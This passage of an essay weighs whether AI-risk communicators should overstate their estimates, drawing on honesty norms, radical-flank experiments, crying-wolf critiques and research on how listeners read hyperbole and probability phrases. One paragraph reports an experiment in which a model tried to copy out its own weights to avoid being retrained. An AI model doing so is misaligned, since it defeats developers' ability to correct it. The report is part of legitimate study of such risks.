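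The same reasoning can produce an early date without any misreporting. Suppose the forecaster whose median for AI doing any office job was 2038 considers each year of preparing too late four times as bad as each year of preparing too early. Her expected loss is lowest if she prepares for the date by which she thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of having arrived, since 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5. On her log-normal distribution, that date is early in 2034. "Be ready by 2034" is therefore an honest headline for her, but "AI will do every office job by 2034" is not, because she gives that only a one-in-five chance.

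Defenders can answer that real listeners don't do this sum. A commenter on Soares's post warned that people often hear appeals to care about something very unlikely because the consequences would be enormous, and have learned to ignore them. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied AI danger thinks the chance is really small, and that people who fall back on "even if it's very small" do damage. Another commenter objected that some educated sceptics do put it at or below 1%. Someone who puts it at 10%, though, can follow Soares's advice without exaggerating, because 10% is a large chance of dying. His test is whether a speaker has plainly named the real problem, not "have you caused them as much concern as you can manage to".

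Other listeners may understand a 10% risk and decide to accept it for the sake of what AI could bring. One forum participant reported that many people react this way, and another suggested that they have different values, perhaps caring less about the distant future. Since such people already understand the risk, telling them it is 50% would get them to act on the speaker's values by giving them a false belief.

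Honest reporting works less well when everyone believes the right figure and still does too little. A climate treaty benefits the whole world, but each country pays its own costs and receives only part of the benefit. If joining costs a country 3 units and brings the world 10, of which the country gets 1, a well-informed government stays out. If it thinks the damage from climate change is four times as bad as it is, it expects a benefit of 4 and joins, and the world ends up 7 units better off.

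Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information manipulation and climate agreements*, use a formal model of climate treaties to defend exaggeration. They found that, judged after the fact, it could lead more countries to join, which would eventually raise global welfare, and they proposed "information manipulation" as a mechanism to use alongside taxes and quotas. Judged in advance, however, its effect on both participation and welfare was ambiguous. One likely reason is that governments that expect inflated reports will also doubt accurate ones.

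The economist Jayson Lusk, in *Information manipulation a good idea*, asked how anyone could know that exaggeration would produce the right amount of response and not divert resources from better uses. He also asked how the public would react to the next campaign after learning that this one had exaggerated.

With AI, more alarm might not produce more caution. Soares recounts that Vice President J.D. Vance, shortly after reading *AI 2027*, was asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Soares took this as a good sign, since Vance was engaging with the real issues. But a more frightening forecast could also strengthen the case for racing, which would work against a speaker who wants a slowdown. The argument from unequal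 errors assumes that excess concern does little harm, and that would be false if the concern sped up the race.

### Making moderate demands look reasonable

The last argument concerns the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold at a given time. Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst, developed the idea in the 1990s. People judge a demand partly by comparing it with others they have heard, so a campaigner who calls for a total ban on advanced AI may make compulsory safety tests look mild. On this view, an extreme headline can succeed even if nobody believes it.

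Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the climate experiment, everyone read about a group called Climate Action Today and then about a moderate one, Global Warming Warning. The researchers varied the first group's demands and behavior, kept the description of the moderate group the same, and then measured support for the moderate group.

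| Behaviour of the first group | It wants to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years | It wants to end all fossil fuel use within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful marches and teach-ins | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Damaging property, throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical behaviour raised average support for the moderates by about four points, or a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical demand made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment on animal rights, radical tactics produced an equally small gain. In that experiment, a radical demand made people identify more with the moderates but didn't significantly raise support for them. In both experiments, groups with radical demands or radical tactics lost support themselves.

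An alarming headline is much more like a radical demand than like throwing stones, so these results do little to support the argument. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as more reliable information than its agenda, which the group crafts to present itself. They also warn that their design favoured a benefit for moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They add that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade people that the factions are one group.

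"Defund the police" is the usual example of such a reversal. Activists took up the slogan after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Some defended it by arguing that a maximal demand would make moderate reforms look centrist. Republicans then attached it to Democrats across the country, including many who had never supported it. In a survey reported by Good Authority, a political science site, Democrats, Republicans and independents all supported the protests less when the question described them as being about defunding the police. Most Black respondents supported them under either description.

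In *Mass support for proposals to reshape policing*, Vaughn, Peyton and Huber found strong support for police reform but opposition to defunding or abolishing the police, both as slogans and as policies. A milder phrase would not have made defunding or abolition popular. Reform kept its support despite the slogan, although neither survey shows how much it would have had if nobody had proposed defunding. For many activists, the slogan was also a sincere demand.

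Sincere extremists make the theory hard to apply to AI. The theory requires an extreme speaker who makes a moderate one look better by comparison, but the extreme speaker doesn't have to be pretending. Yudkowsky and Soares already tell the public that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and they mean it. If claims like theirs make a 10% estimate sound moderate, a researcher who believes the risk is 10% benefits from reporting it accurately. If she announces 50% instead, she takes on some of the extremists' unpopularity and leaves one fewer moderate for the strategy to help.

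## The case against overstating

People who reject overstatement disagree about what to do instead. Some favour careful reporting, mostly because they fear losing credibility. They might advise a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% to report that figure with its uncertainty and avoid saying anything that critics might later call a false alarm. Others think her colleagues already sound too timid, and mostly fear that nobody will grasp how worried they are. They might advise her to say as bluntly as she can that a 10% chance of everyone dying is outrageous.

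### Saving credibility for a crisis

Scott Alexander described the fear of losing credibility in his *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible*, five years before he worked on *AI 2027*. *Human Compatible* is a book about superintelligence by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Alexander admired how normal Russell made the subject sound. Russell did this partly by starting with harms newspapers already covered, such as deepfakes (forged videos made with AI), biased algorithms and automation. Alexander thought the evidence for several of these harms was weak. He granted that Russell knew most of the objections, but thought a less careful reader would miss them.

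Some American conservatives ask why anyone should believe climatologists about global warming when they used to worry about global cooling. Alexander thought this history was wrong, but he could imagine people in 2040 making the same argument about AI scientists and deepfakes. He asked whether people worried about AI would "cry wolf one too many times and lose our credibility before crunch time". A warning in a quiet year may change very little, while one that comes when a government has a few weeks to decide could change a great deal. A speaker who exaggerates early may therefore gain little from the attention and be disbelieved later, when a warning matters most.

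Alexander then rejected his own argument because he thought society hardly ever punishes people for being wrong. He asked whether people who had said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or that global warming wasn't real, had lost any status. He concluded that Russell's approach was probably a brilliant strategy with no downsides, though he still felt an "ick" reaction to associating with claims that might be inaccurate.

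Alexander's list supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Most of his examples are political causes with loyal supporters, who may forgive their own side. Someone warning about AI has to convince people who are undecided or opposed. Measuring how much a failed forecast damages that person's credibility would take evidence, and Alexander offered only impressions.

### How critics keep score

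By late 2024, critics commonly accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit that December, the columnist Kevin Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. A writer sympathetic to the advocates then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody sent one that qualified, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the writer's views.

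People did send other examples. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had published a report in 2023 that put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models above the lower limit. Others pointed to GPT-2, the 2019 language model that OpenAI held back at first. Many remember this as a claim that the model was catastrophically dangerous, but the worry was about misinformation and similar misuse. Both were precautions that critics had counted as predictions of disaster.

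Reporting an estimate carefully therefore won't stop people from accusing a speaker of crying wolf, but it lets her point to what she actually said. Someone who deliberately announced 20%, or used a title with a year she didn't believe, can't defend herself that way. The writer who collected the examples advised speakers to stress their uncertainty, present proposed rules as insurance against a possibility, and make fewer forecasts with specific dates. The writer also conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years, it would be fair to say that the community had cried wolf.

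Other people's exaggerations can also make a careful speaker less credible. Around the same time, researchers reported an experiment in which a model sometimes tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, after being told that its developer would retrain it to behave badly. A popular social media account presented this as a sign that everyone might be dead soon. One of the researchers complained that the post implied an escape attempt outside the laboratory. A reader thought the post was a fair summary, since any short version drops context. Another replied that if you drugged a man to make him aggressive and he then attacked someone, it would be unfair to report only that he was dangerous.

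Warnings of extinction are especially hard to judge by results. If people ignore a correct warning, no one is left to credit the speaker, and if they heed it, critics can say the danger was imaginary. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the millennium bug, and many people now remember it as a panic because so little went wrong. Anyone who warns of extinction can therefore build a good record only through smaller, checkable forecasts, where exaggeration is easiest to catch.

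### Information that listeners can use

Zack M. Davis, who wrote the first comment under the *Book Review*, told Alexander to listen to the "ick" reaction. Davis pointed out that the crying-wolf argument supports honesty only as a way to keep people's trust, but people also need accurate information to make their own decisions. If a speaker reports the evidence that actually convinced her, listeners can combine it with everything else they know. His example was the claim that a donor can save a life for $3,000. If that figure is false, people are spending a lot of money because of false information, whether or not they ever find out.

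*Deep Honesty*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, makes the same point about everyday life. Other people always know things you don't, and being open with them lets them combine their knowledge with yours.

An inflated figure can lead such a listener to the wrong decision. Suppose the researcher's evidence supports a 10% risk, which is odds of 1 to 9. An official has separate evidence, perhaps from a classified test, that cuts the odds by two-thirds. Combining the two should give him odds of 1 to 27, or 3.6%. If she announces 20% and he takes it at face value, he starts from 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 12, or 7.7%. If a precaution is worth taking only above 5%, he will take it when he shouldn't. If he suspects that she has inflated the figure but doesn't know by how much, he can't tell where to start, and her research is much less useful to him.

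This argument holds even if nobody catches the speaker, so Alexander's reply that society forgives error doesn't answer it. The argument also holds whichever way the official's own evidence points. If his evidence had tripled the odds, he should have arrived at 25%, but starting from the inflated figure he would have arrived at 43%.

Davis also quoted a maxim that the part of you that distorts what you say to others also distorts your own thoughts. A campaigner who repeats "20%" for years may come to believe it. She would then no longer be overstating, but only because her central estimate had changed without evidence.

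### Naming the danger plainly

Nate Soares thinks that people who understand the dangers of AI err mainly by understating them. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he accuses many of them, especially in Washington, of cowardice. He is criticizing what they say rather than their tone. A speaker can be polite, admit that a senator may disagree, and still name what she thinks is the real problem.

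In his view, someone can tell a listener that AI is "your most likely cause of death" if they believe it. But someone whose main fear is superintelligence should not say instead that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, because that statement, though true, hides what worries the speaker.

He supports the advice with stories about officials. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI systems would improve themselves and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

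The story shows that advisers can be more timid than the person they advise, but not that bluntness changes minds, since this official already agreed. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is also not typical, and Soares says he can't share all the details of such meetings.

His second case is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and seek rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it thought it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too mild, because politicians took it for an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors. If its drafters thought everyone might die, he wrote, asking for annual reports would look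 "fishy".

Soares admits that the veto fits both accounts and so isn't evidence for one over the other. In the discussion under his post, he recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he added that he might be remembering with hindsight. A critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

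The endorsements for his and Yudkowsky's book are better evidence, partly because he describes how they got them:

- They sent unsolicited emails to famous people and received few replies.
- Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book privately.
- Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
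- Among people they could reach through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, most gave a solid endorsement.

Five out of seven is striking for a book with that title. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what was acceptable in Washington. But seven is a small group, the two authors tried and failed to keep a table of all their requests, and nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison. Endorsers may also think the subject deserves attention while putting the risk far below the authors' figure. Soares himself notes that courage working in 2025 would not prove that it would have worked in 2023. One commenter thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

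A campaign group that briefs British lawmakers individually about extinction risk reports that more than 110 of them, about half of those it has briefed, went on to support its campaign. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction makes politicians stop listening. But here too, no comparison group heard a more cautious message, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more open to it than those who refuse.

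None of this evidence supports exaggeration, since the speakers presumably meant what they said. But blunt speakers can still end up exaggerating. Soares complains that people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% give officials a wavering answer, when they all agree that the race to superintelligence is reckless. Someone with an estimate near 25% objected that saying "this should stop" would overstate his view, because many ways of stopping could make things worse. Another researcher, who does not believe the book's title, agreed with Soares about not sounding ashamed but warned against talking as if a contentious claim were obvious to the listener.

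These objections are compatible with a statement that serves both camps, such as "I think there's roughly a one in ten chance that this kills everyone, and nobody should be allowed to take that chance." It gives the estimate and makes clear how bad the speaker thinks the situation is. Neel Nanda, who prefers "more than 20%" to near certainty, is disputing which number the evidence supports.

### Strategic understatement

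The timid speakers Soares describes are usually following a plan. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, heard the reasoning behind it from AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. As they describe it, the speaker thinks it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this isn't feasible, so she will advocate something that is. She believes that endorsing anything too extreme would make people take her less seriously on the feasible things, so she will be tactical in what she says while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour told readers who recognised themselves in this that those readers were hiding their beliefs.

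A speaker who deliberately understates picks a headline weaker than her central estimate because of the effect she expects it to have, just as one who overstates picks a stronger one. David Manheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, disputes the assumption that such effects are predictable. He accepts that the range of acceptable opinion exists and moves, but denies that a speaker can know enough to steer it. She would have to know which audiences matter, who will pass her words on and in what form, what her opponents will infer about her side, and whether they will take over her phrase and give it another meaning. All these people are also adjusting to one another, and some have strategies of their own.

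Manheim thinks people overrate their skill at framing because they learn from the successes. After public opinion changes, it is easy to credit a particular message, but nobody writes about the clever framing that had no effect.

Manheim's main example is AI. He writes that for years many effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its money and time) avoided talking plainly about extinction for fear of sounding alarmist. Then AI improved, the public became interested almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began to discuss extinction without any of the careful preparation. Manheim concludes that the movement had changed how it spoke more than it had changed the debate. He concedes that most of the credibility it built in those years seems to have helped, and that its members disagreed about the risk, so some of the hedging accurately reflected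 divided opinion.

People still disagree about how much understatement there was. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whose comments prompted Manheim's essay, accused effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders of playing games with their message. Alexander replied that they had been quite open. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run the movement's largest funder, had put his probability of doom at 50% on his blog, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that Amodei gave that figure when asked on stage, and that people should be judged by the average of their statements, weighted by how prominent they try to make each one. Another researcher, who knows the funder's staff well, said Bensinger had badly misdescribed their views.

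If Bensinger's test is right, publishing an honest figure somewhere isn't enough. A strong title with the honest figure in a footnote would fail, and so would a bland press release with one frank interview.

Manheim's argument applies more strongly to some forms of overstatement than others. Announcing an extreme demand to make a moderate one look reasonable depends on a long chain of other people's reactions. Announcing a 20% risk because listeners will halve it requires only one prediction, about how each listener will respond. Manheim thinks even direct reactions are hard to forecast, but he allows that strategic communication can succeed with a well-defined audience, a short chain of causes and quick feedback. A researcher who regularly briefs one minister might meet those conditions. But she could also explain her estimate to him, and she has more to lose if he learns she inflated it.

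Every speaker chooses words by guessing their effect, so Manheim needs a line between acceptable guessing and the kind he rejects. One commenter raised this with the phrase "grown, not crafted", which Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain how companies make AI systems. The pair presumably chose it because they expected readers to understand it. Manheim replied that he objects to saying something because of how the reactions will change what other people find acceptable, not to trying to get an idea across. He sees a gradient between the two, with no sharp boundary. He recommends that someone who doesn't want to say what she thinks tell people openly that she won't discuss it.

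### Can an overstatement be honest?

The simplest rule of honesty is never to say anything literally false. This rules out announcing a 20% risk you don't believe, but it allows a speaker to talk about terrorists to avoid mentioning superintelligence. It also allows "AI could end humanity by 2034" when the chance is one in a million, because the sentence is still literally true. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* objects that ordinary language is too ambiguous for a rule based on literal meaning, since people use the same words in many ways.

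A different rule, called "Bayesian honesty", came out of the discussion around Yudkowsky's essay *Meta-Honesty*. It forbids telling people anything that you expect to move their beliefs in the wrong direction. In practice, that means away from your own best estimate, since you have no other access to the truth. Careful reporters and blunt speakers can both appeal to this rule, because it rules out headlines that mislead in either direction, even if they are true.

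An advocate of overstatement can also appeal to it, because she inflates her estimate so that doubtful listeners will end up at 10%, the figure she believes.

Her defence works for one listener whose reaction she can predict. Three imaginary readers show what happens in public.

| Reader | Belief beforehand | After reading "10%" | After reading "20%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubter, who moves 40% of the way towards any figure | 2% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
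| A trusting reader, who adopts the figure | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| An alarmed reader, who moves halfway | 40% | 25% | 30% |

The stronger headline works almost perfectly on the doubter. It moves the trusting reader from two points below the estimate to ten points above it, which breaks the rule. The alarmed reader ends up closer to 10% than before, but the plain figure would have brought them closer still.

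The advocate could reply that most of the public are doubters. If nine readers in ten are, the stronger headline cuts the average error from 4.3 points to 1.7. That is a real gain, but the rule concerns what a speaker does to each person she addresses, and she misleads the reader who takes her at her word. Trusting readers may also matter more than their numbers suggest, since they could include an official who puts expert figures straight into a cost-benefit calculation, or a journalist who prints them.

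Overstating the risk misleads even a listener who doubts the researcher. If he thinks she is too gloomy and moves only part of the way toward her stated 20%, he now has roughly the right view of AI risk, but he wrongly believes that 20% is her real estimate. He will count it as such when he later asks what experts believe. A speaker who talks only about terrorists causes the same kind of error. She may leave an unconcerned official more worried, and so closer to her own view, but he will wrongly think that terrorism is what frightens her.

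Yudkowsky's own proposal in *Meta-Honesty* exposes another weakness. He suggests not lying when a normal, highly honest person wouldn't and, if asked, being absolutely honest about when you would lie or mislead. Suppose a listener asks the researcher whether she ever inflates her figures to allow for disbelief. Admitting it would defeat the purpose, denying it would be a lie about her own honesty, and refusing to answer would make him suspicious.

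People would accept some deceptions if they learned of them. A man who is always late may be grateful that his friends tell him seven o'clock when they mean half past, and might even ask them to continue. Few people would be grateful to learn that a scientist had doubled a risk figure for their benefit, because she had decided for them that they couldn't handle the real one. An advocate of overstating can still answer that preventing extinction matters more than their objections, but she is then arguing that the stakes justify breaking the rule against deceiving people in ways they would reject, and can no longer claim to be following it.

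## How listeners interpret exaggeration

A woman who says she waited a million years for a restaurant table has said something false, but she hasn't deceived her friends, who understand that the wait was long and annoyed her. Readers might likewise know not to take strong headlines about AI literally. An advocate of overstatement could then argue that the exaggeration misleads nobody because everyone recognises it. Whether that argument works depends on how people infer what a speaker means from the speaker's words, which linguists, philosophers and psychologists study in the field of pragmatics.

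### Open and hidden exaggeration

Much of the field goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people treat conversation as cooperative. Speakers normally follow certain maxims, and listeners assume that they do. Two of the maxims concern truth: don't say what you believe to be false, and don't say things you lack adequate evidence for. A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead. But a speaker can also flout a maxim by breaking it so blatantly that listeners can't suppose she is trying to mislead them, so they look for something else she might mean.

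Grice gives "Every nice girl loves a sailor" as an example of hyperbole without explaining it, but his account of irony covers it well enough. Suppose a man has betrayed your secret to a business rival, and you call him "a fine friend" to people who know this. They can see that you don't believe it, and they know that you know they can see it. Someone who had not heard about the betrayal would be misled into thinking you were praising him.

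A researcher who announces a 20% risk when she believes it is 10% breaks the first maxim quietly, because nothing about the figure shows listeners that she doesn't believe it. They may suspect that campaigners exaggerate in general without recognising that this speaker does not mean this number. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* similarly distinguishes honest hyperbole, in which a speaker uses a false statement to clarify something true, from dishonest hyperbole, in which what she emphasises need not be true.

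### How $10,000 comes to mean "too expensive"

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. Their example is a buyer who says that an electric kettle cost $10,000. The model works in three steps:

1. An imaginary literal listener believes every word. He concludes that the kettle cost $10,000 and, since almost anyone would resent paying that, that the buyer thinks it was too expensive.
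2. The buyer predicts his reaction and picks words that suit her goal. She may want to convey the price, her opinion of it, or both. If she only wants to convey her opinion, "$10,000" is a good choice, because the wrong price doesn't matter to her.
3. The real listener doesn't know her goal. He considers every combination of price, opinion and goal that could have led her to say "$10,000", and weighs each by how likely it was before she spoke.

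In symbols, the real listener's belief in a price *s* and an opinion *a*, after hearing the words *u*, is

P(*s*, *a* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × P(*a* | *s*) × Σ P(*g*) × S(*u* | *s*, *a*, *g*)

The sum runs over the possible goals *g*, and S is the probability that a speaker with that price, opinion and goal would choose those words.

As an invented example, suppose a kettle can cost only $50, $500 or $10,000, and the buyer would find these prices too high with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 100%. Suppose also that the three goals are equally likely, and that one listener knows roughly what kettles cost while the other has no idea.

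| Price | Informed listener, before | Informed listener, after "$10,000" | Uninformed listener, before | Uninformed listener, after "$10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80% | 36% | 33% | 2% |
| $500 | 19.9% | 62% | 33% | 13% |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 33% | 85% |

Both listeners end up certain that the buyer thinks the kettle was too expensive. The informed listener decides it probably cost $500, while the uninformed one believes the price she stated.

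Kao and colleagues asked 30 Americans how likely a kettle, a watch and a laptop were to cost various amounts from about $50 to about $10,000, and another 30 how likely a buyer was to think each price too high. In the main experiment, 120 people read short scenes in which a friend asked a buyer whether an item was expensive and the buyer replied, for example, "It cost 1,000 dollars". They then rated how likely the item was to have actually cost various amounts. The model's predictions and these ratings had a correlation of 0.968. Tuning two of the model's settings to the ratings improved the match, but the information about prices came from the separate surveys.

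People were more likely to interpret a stated price as an exaggeration when it was less plausible for the item, as the model predicted. In a second experiment, 160 people learned both the true price and what the buyer had said. When the true price was the same, they rated a buyer who exaggerated as more likely to find the item too expensive than one who stated the price accurately. The model predicted these ratings less closely, with a correlation of 0.775, though the ratings were noisy.

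When the model had no knowledge of prices and treated each one as equally likely, it stopped reproducing the way people interpret exaggeration. Listeners can correct for hyperbole only if they already know the plausible range. *Quantifying Hyperbole* similarly describes people as correcting exaggerations with information from memory. For example, someone who hears about a fish the size of a whale can correct for the exaggeration because they have some idea how big fish are.

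Knowing the range may not be enough either. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) found that the AI systems they tested interpreted exaggerated numbers very differently from people. The systems had the relevant background knowledge but did not reason with it as people do.

### Recognising hyperbole about AI

There is no agreed range for AI risk as there is for kettle prices. Informed estimates run from the surveyed researchers' median of 5% to Yudkowsky's apparent near certainty. Almost any figure a campaigner might announce is one that some well-informed person sincerely believes, so almost none would be blatantly false.

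A sceptic who is sure that the risk is tiny resembles the informed listener in the table, and is likely to take "AI will kill us all" as a sign that the speaker is very worried. Someone who has never thought about the subject resembles the uninformed listener and may believe the claim. If so, exaggeration has less effect on the sceptics it was meant for than on people who would have believed an accurate figure.

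Exaggerating more wouldn't help either. Once the informed listener decides that the buyer is only complaining, he considers $500 just as likely relative to $50 whether she says $10,000 or $1 million. He settles near the top of the range he already thought plausible. Doubling a figure so that listeners will halve it works only if they use the number, and people who recognise hyperbole mostly ignore the number. Listeners do often move part of the way towards an adviser's figure, but through a different process.

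The informed listener's belief in the literal price did rise twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. That hardly matters for the price of a kettle, but a similar rise might matter for the risk of extinction. An advocate could count it as a gain, although the sceptic would be giving more credence to a claim that the speaker knows is too strong. This extends a model of prices to AI risk, a subject on which Kao and colleagues did not test it.

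The experiments also had a different setting. The friend had asked whether the item was expensive, which made the buyer's opinion relevant. An official who asks how likely a catastrophe is wants an estimate, and a figure that only conveys the speaker's feelings doesn't answer the question. Grice also mentions gesture and tone of voice as clues that a speaker lacks good evidence for what he is saying, but a printed title has neither.

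Some readers will take a title as hyperbole because they expect publishers to exaggerate. A reader who assumes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is marketing will conclude only that Yudkowsky and Soares are very worried, when they mean something close to the literal claim. Grice notes that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning by adding a clause, and Yudkowsky and Soares do this in the book by denying that the claim is hyperbole. But someone who has seen only the cover won't have read the denial.

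*(RSA)^2* (2025) describes a related model, in which the listener considers which rhetorical strategy the speaker may be using, such as literal speech, hyperbole or understatement. Among people who warn about AI, some want to overstate the risk, others speak literally, and the cautious advisers whom Soares criticises say less than they think. Suppose a listener hears "20%" and considers it equally likely that the speaker has doubled her estimate, reported it accurately or halved it. Her real estimate would be 10%, 20% or 40%, which averages about 23%, so the listener has good reason to doubt the figure but no reason to lower it.

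### Why a date sounds literal

If a report's title predicted superintelligence by this afternoon, nobody would treat it as a forecast, because the date is absurd and everyone knows that everyone else can see that. Readers could take *AI 2027* as a forecast because, when it appeared, 2027 was early but not absurd, and its lead author had recently held that year as his median estimate.

People tend to hear round numbers loosely and sharp ones exactly, an effect linguists call the pragmatic halo. "It took 30 minutes to get a table" means about half an hour, whereas "32 minutes" sounds like a measurement. Kao and colleagues found that people were significantly more inclined to read prices such as $1,001 exactly than prices such as $1,000. They explain this by assuming that sharp numbers take more effort to say, so a speaker who uses one probably wants to be precise. If years work like prices,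 people will hear "2027" as an exact year, but may hear "2030" as "around the end of the decade".

A reader who rejects the literal date has no obvious substitute for it. Someone who hears an absurd price for a kettle can easily infer a high but ordinary one. When a forecast sounds too early, the true estimate might be 2028, 2035 or never, and nothing in the title helps the reader choose. The reactions in late 2025 fit this account, since critics and newspapers simply compared 2027 with the authors' later median estimates.

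### Words such as "possibly" and "unlikely"

Many warnings use a phrase such as "a real possibility" or "unlikely" instead of a number. People don't assign these phrases fixed probabilities, and their interpretation changes with the severity of the outcome.

*Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) offers the best evidence for strong wording. Patt and Schrag gave a questionnaire to 152 science undergraduates in Boston. Half played television forecasters and chose a phrase to describe to viewers an event that had a 10% chance of happening. The other half played viewers who heard that an event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and chose a range of probabilities for it. In each half, the event was a devastating hurricane for some students and a few early snow flurries for others.

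The forecasters used stronger phrases for the hurricane than for the snow. Viewers given the same phrase for both events assigned the hurricane a lower probability, most often 1–10%, compared with 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag concluded that communicators exaggerate the likelihood of serious events and that audiences expect this and lower their estimates to correct for it. If so, viewers will keep correcting even after a forecaster stops exaggerating, and their estimates will be too low, which is an argument for overstatement.

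But the evidence for that argument is thin. The experiment can't show that the two adjustments cancel out, because viewers never received the forecasters' phrases. Viewers may also have thought that hurricanes hit Boston less often than September snow does, or found the hurricane harder to believe. People can learn how forecasters talk by hearing hundreds of weather forecasts and seeing what happens the next day, but they have had no such practice with warnings of human extinction. Patt and Schrag recommended putting numerical ranges beside the words rather than exaggerating further.

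Later work found the opposite effect. In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported experiments that varied how severe an event was without changing how common it seemed. People took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was severe. An older study by Weber and Hilton, which Patt and Schrag describe, found both effects. Once people knew that several medical conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity and then began to fall as the conditions became life-threatening. It is hard to say whether a threat to everyone's life would raise or lower people's estimates.

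Politeness is one reason estimates might rise. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop insomnia and "possibly" go deaf, two conditions that were about equally common. People rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched the doctor's opinion, and the best match averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Asked whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully, 17% thought he was being tactful about insomnia and 60% thought so about deafness.

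People who thought the doctor was being tactful when he warned of deafness took him to mean a 74% chance, compared with 55% for those who thought he was unsure. The 295 people who thought he was unsure about both conditions gave them nearly the same probability. People were therefore raising the probability because they thought he was softening the news. Listeners may do the same when a researcher tells a nervous audience that AI could "possibly" cause a catastrophe, and if she has already strengthened her wording, the two adjustments will add up. The effect may be weaker for AI, since a public warning is less personal than a diagnosis.

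The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings, such as more than 90% for "very likely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the largest study of how people read these phrases, a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the phrases as much closer to 50% than the panel intended, which raised their estimates for unlikely events and lowered them for likely ones.

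For AI risk, this would help a moderate speaker and hurt an extreme one. If a researcher describes a 10% risk as "very unlikely", her audience will probably hear a higher number, even though she hasn't exaggerated. If Yudkowsky describes near certainty as "very likely", his audience will hear a lower number than he means. So the speakers with the most reason to expect their words to be discounted are those with the highest estimates, who have little room to exaggerate.

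Readers of the IPCC sentences came closer to the intended meaning, and agreed more with one another across languages, when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. Budescu and his colleagues also wrote new definitions based on Americans' everyday understanding of the phrases, then tested them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of the readers' estimates fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. An advocate who overstates a risk needs to predict how far her audience will discount her words, but even researchers who surveyed thousands of people wrote definitions that fitted fewer than half of the estimates.

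Two phrases can also convey the same probability but differ in emphasis. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British participants took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 20%. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "there is a small possibility". Those who read "unlikely" were also more likely to think the scientist disagreed with colleagues (48% against 22%).

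Numbers had a similar effect to the positive phrase. In another experiment, a "10–33% probability" drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen and suggested more scientific agreement than "unlikely" did. The wording made no significant difference to how concerned people felt in that experiment, so a speaker has little reason to expect it to produce alarm. It may still affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% can therefore say "there is a 10% chance that this kills everyone" instead of "this probably won't kill everyone", and gain some emphasis without losing accuracy.

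### Exaggeration and trust in the speaker

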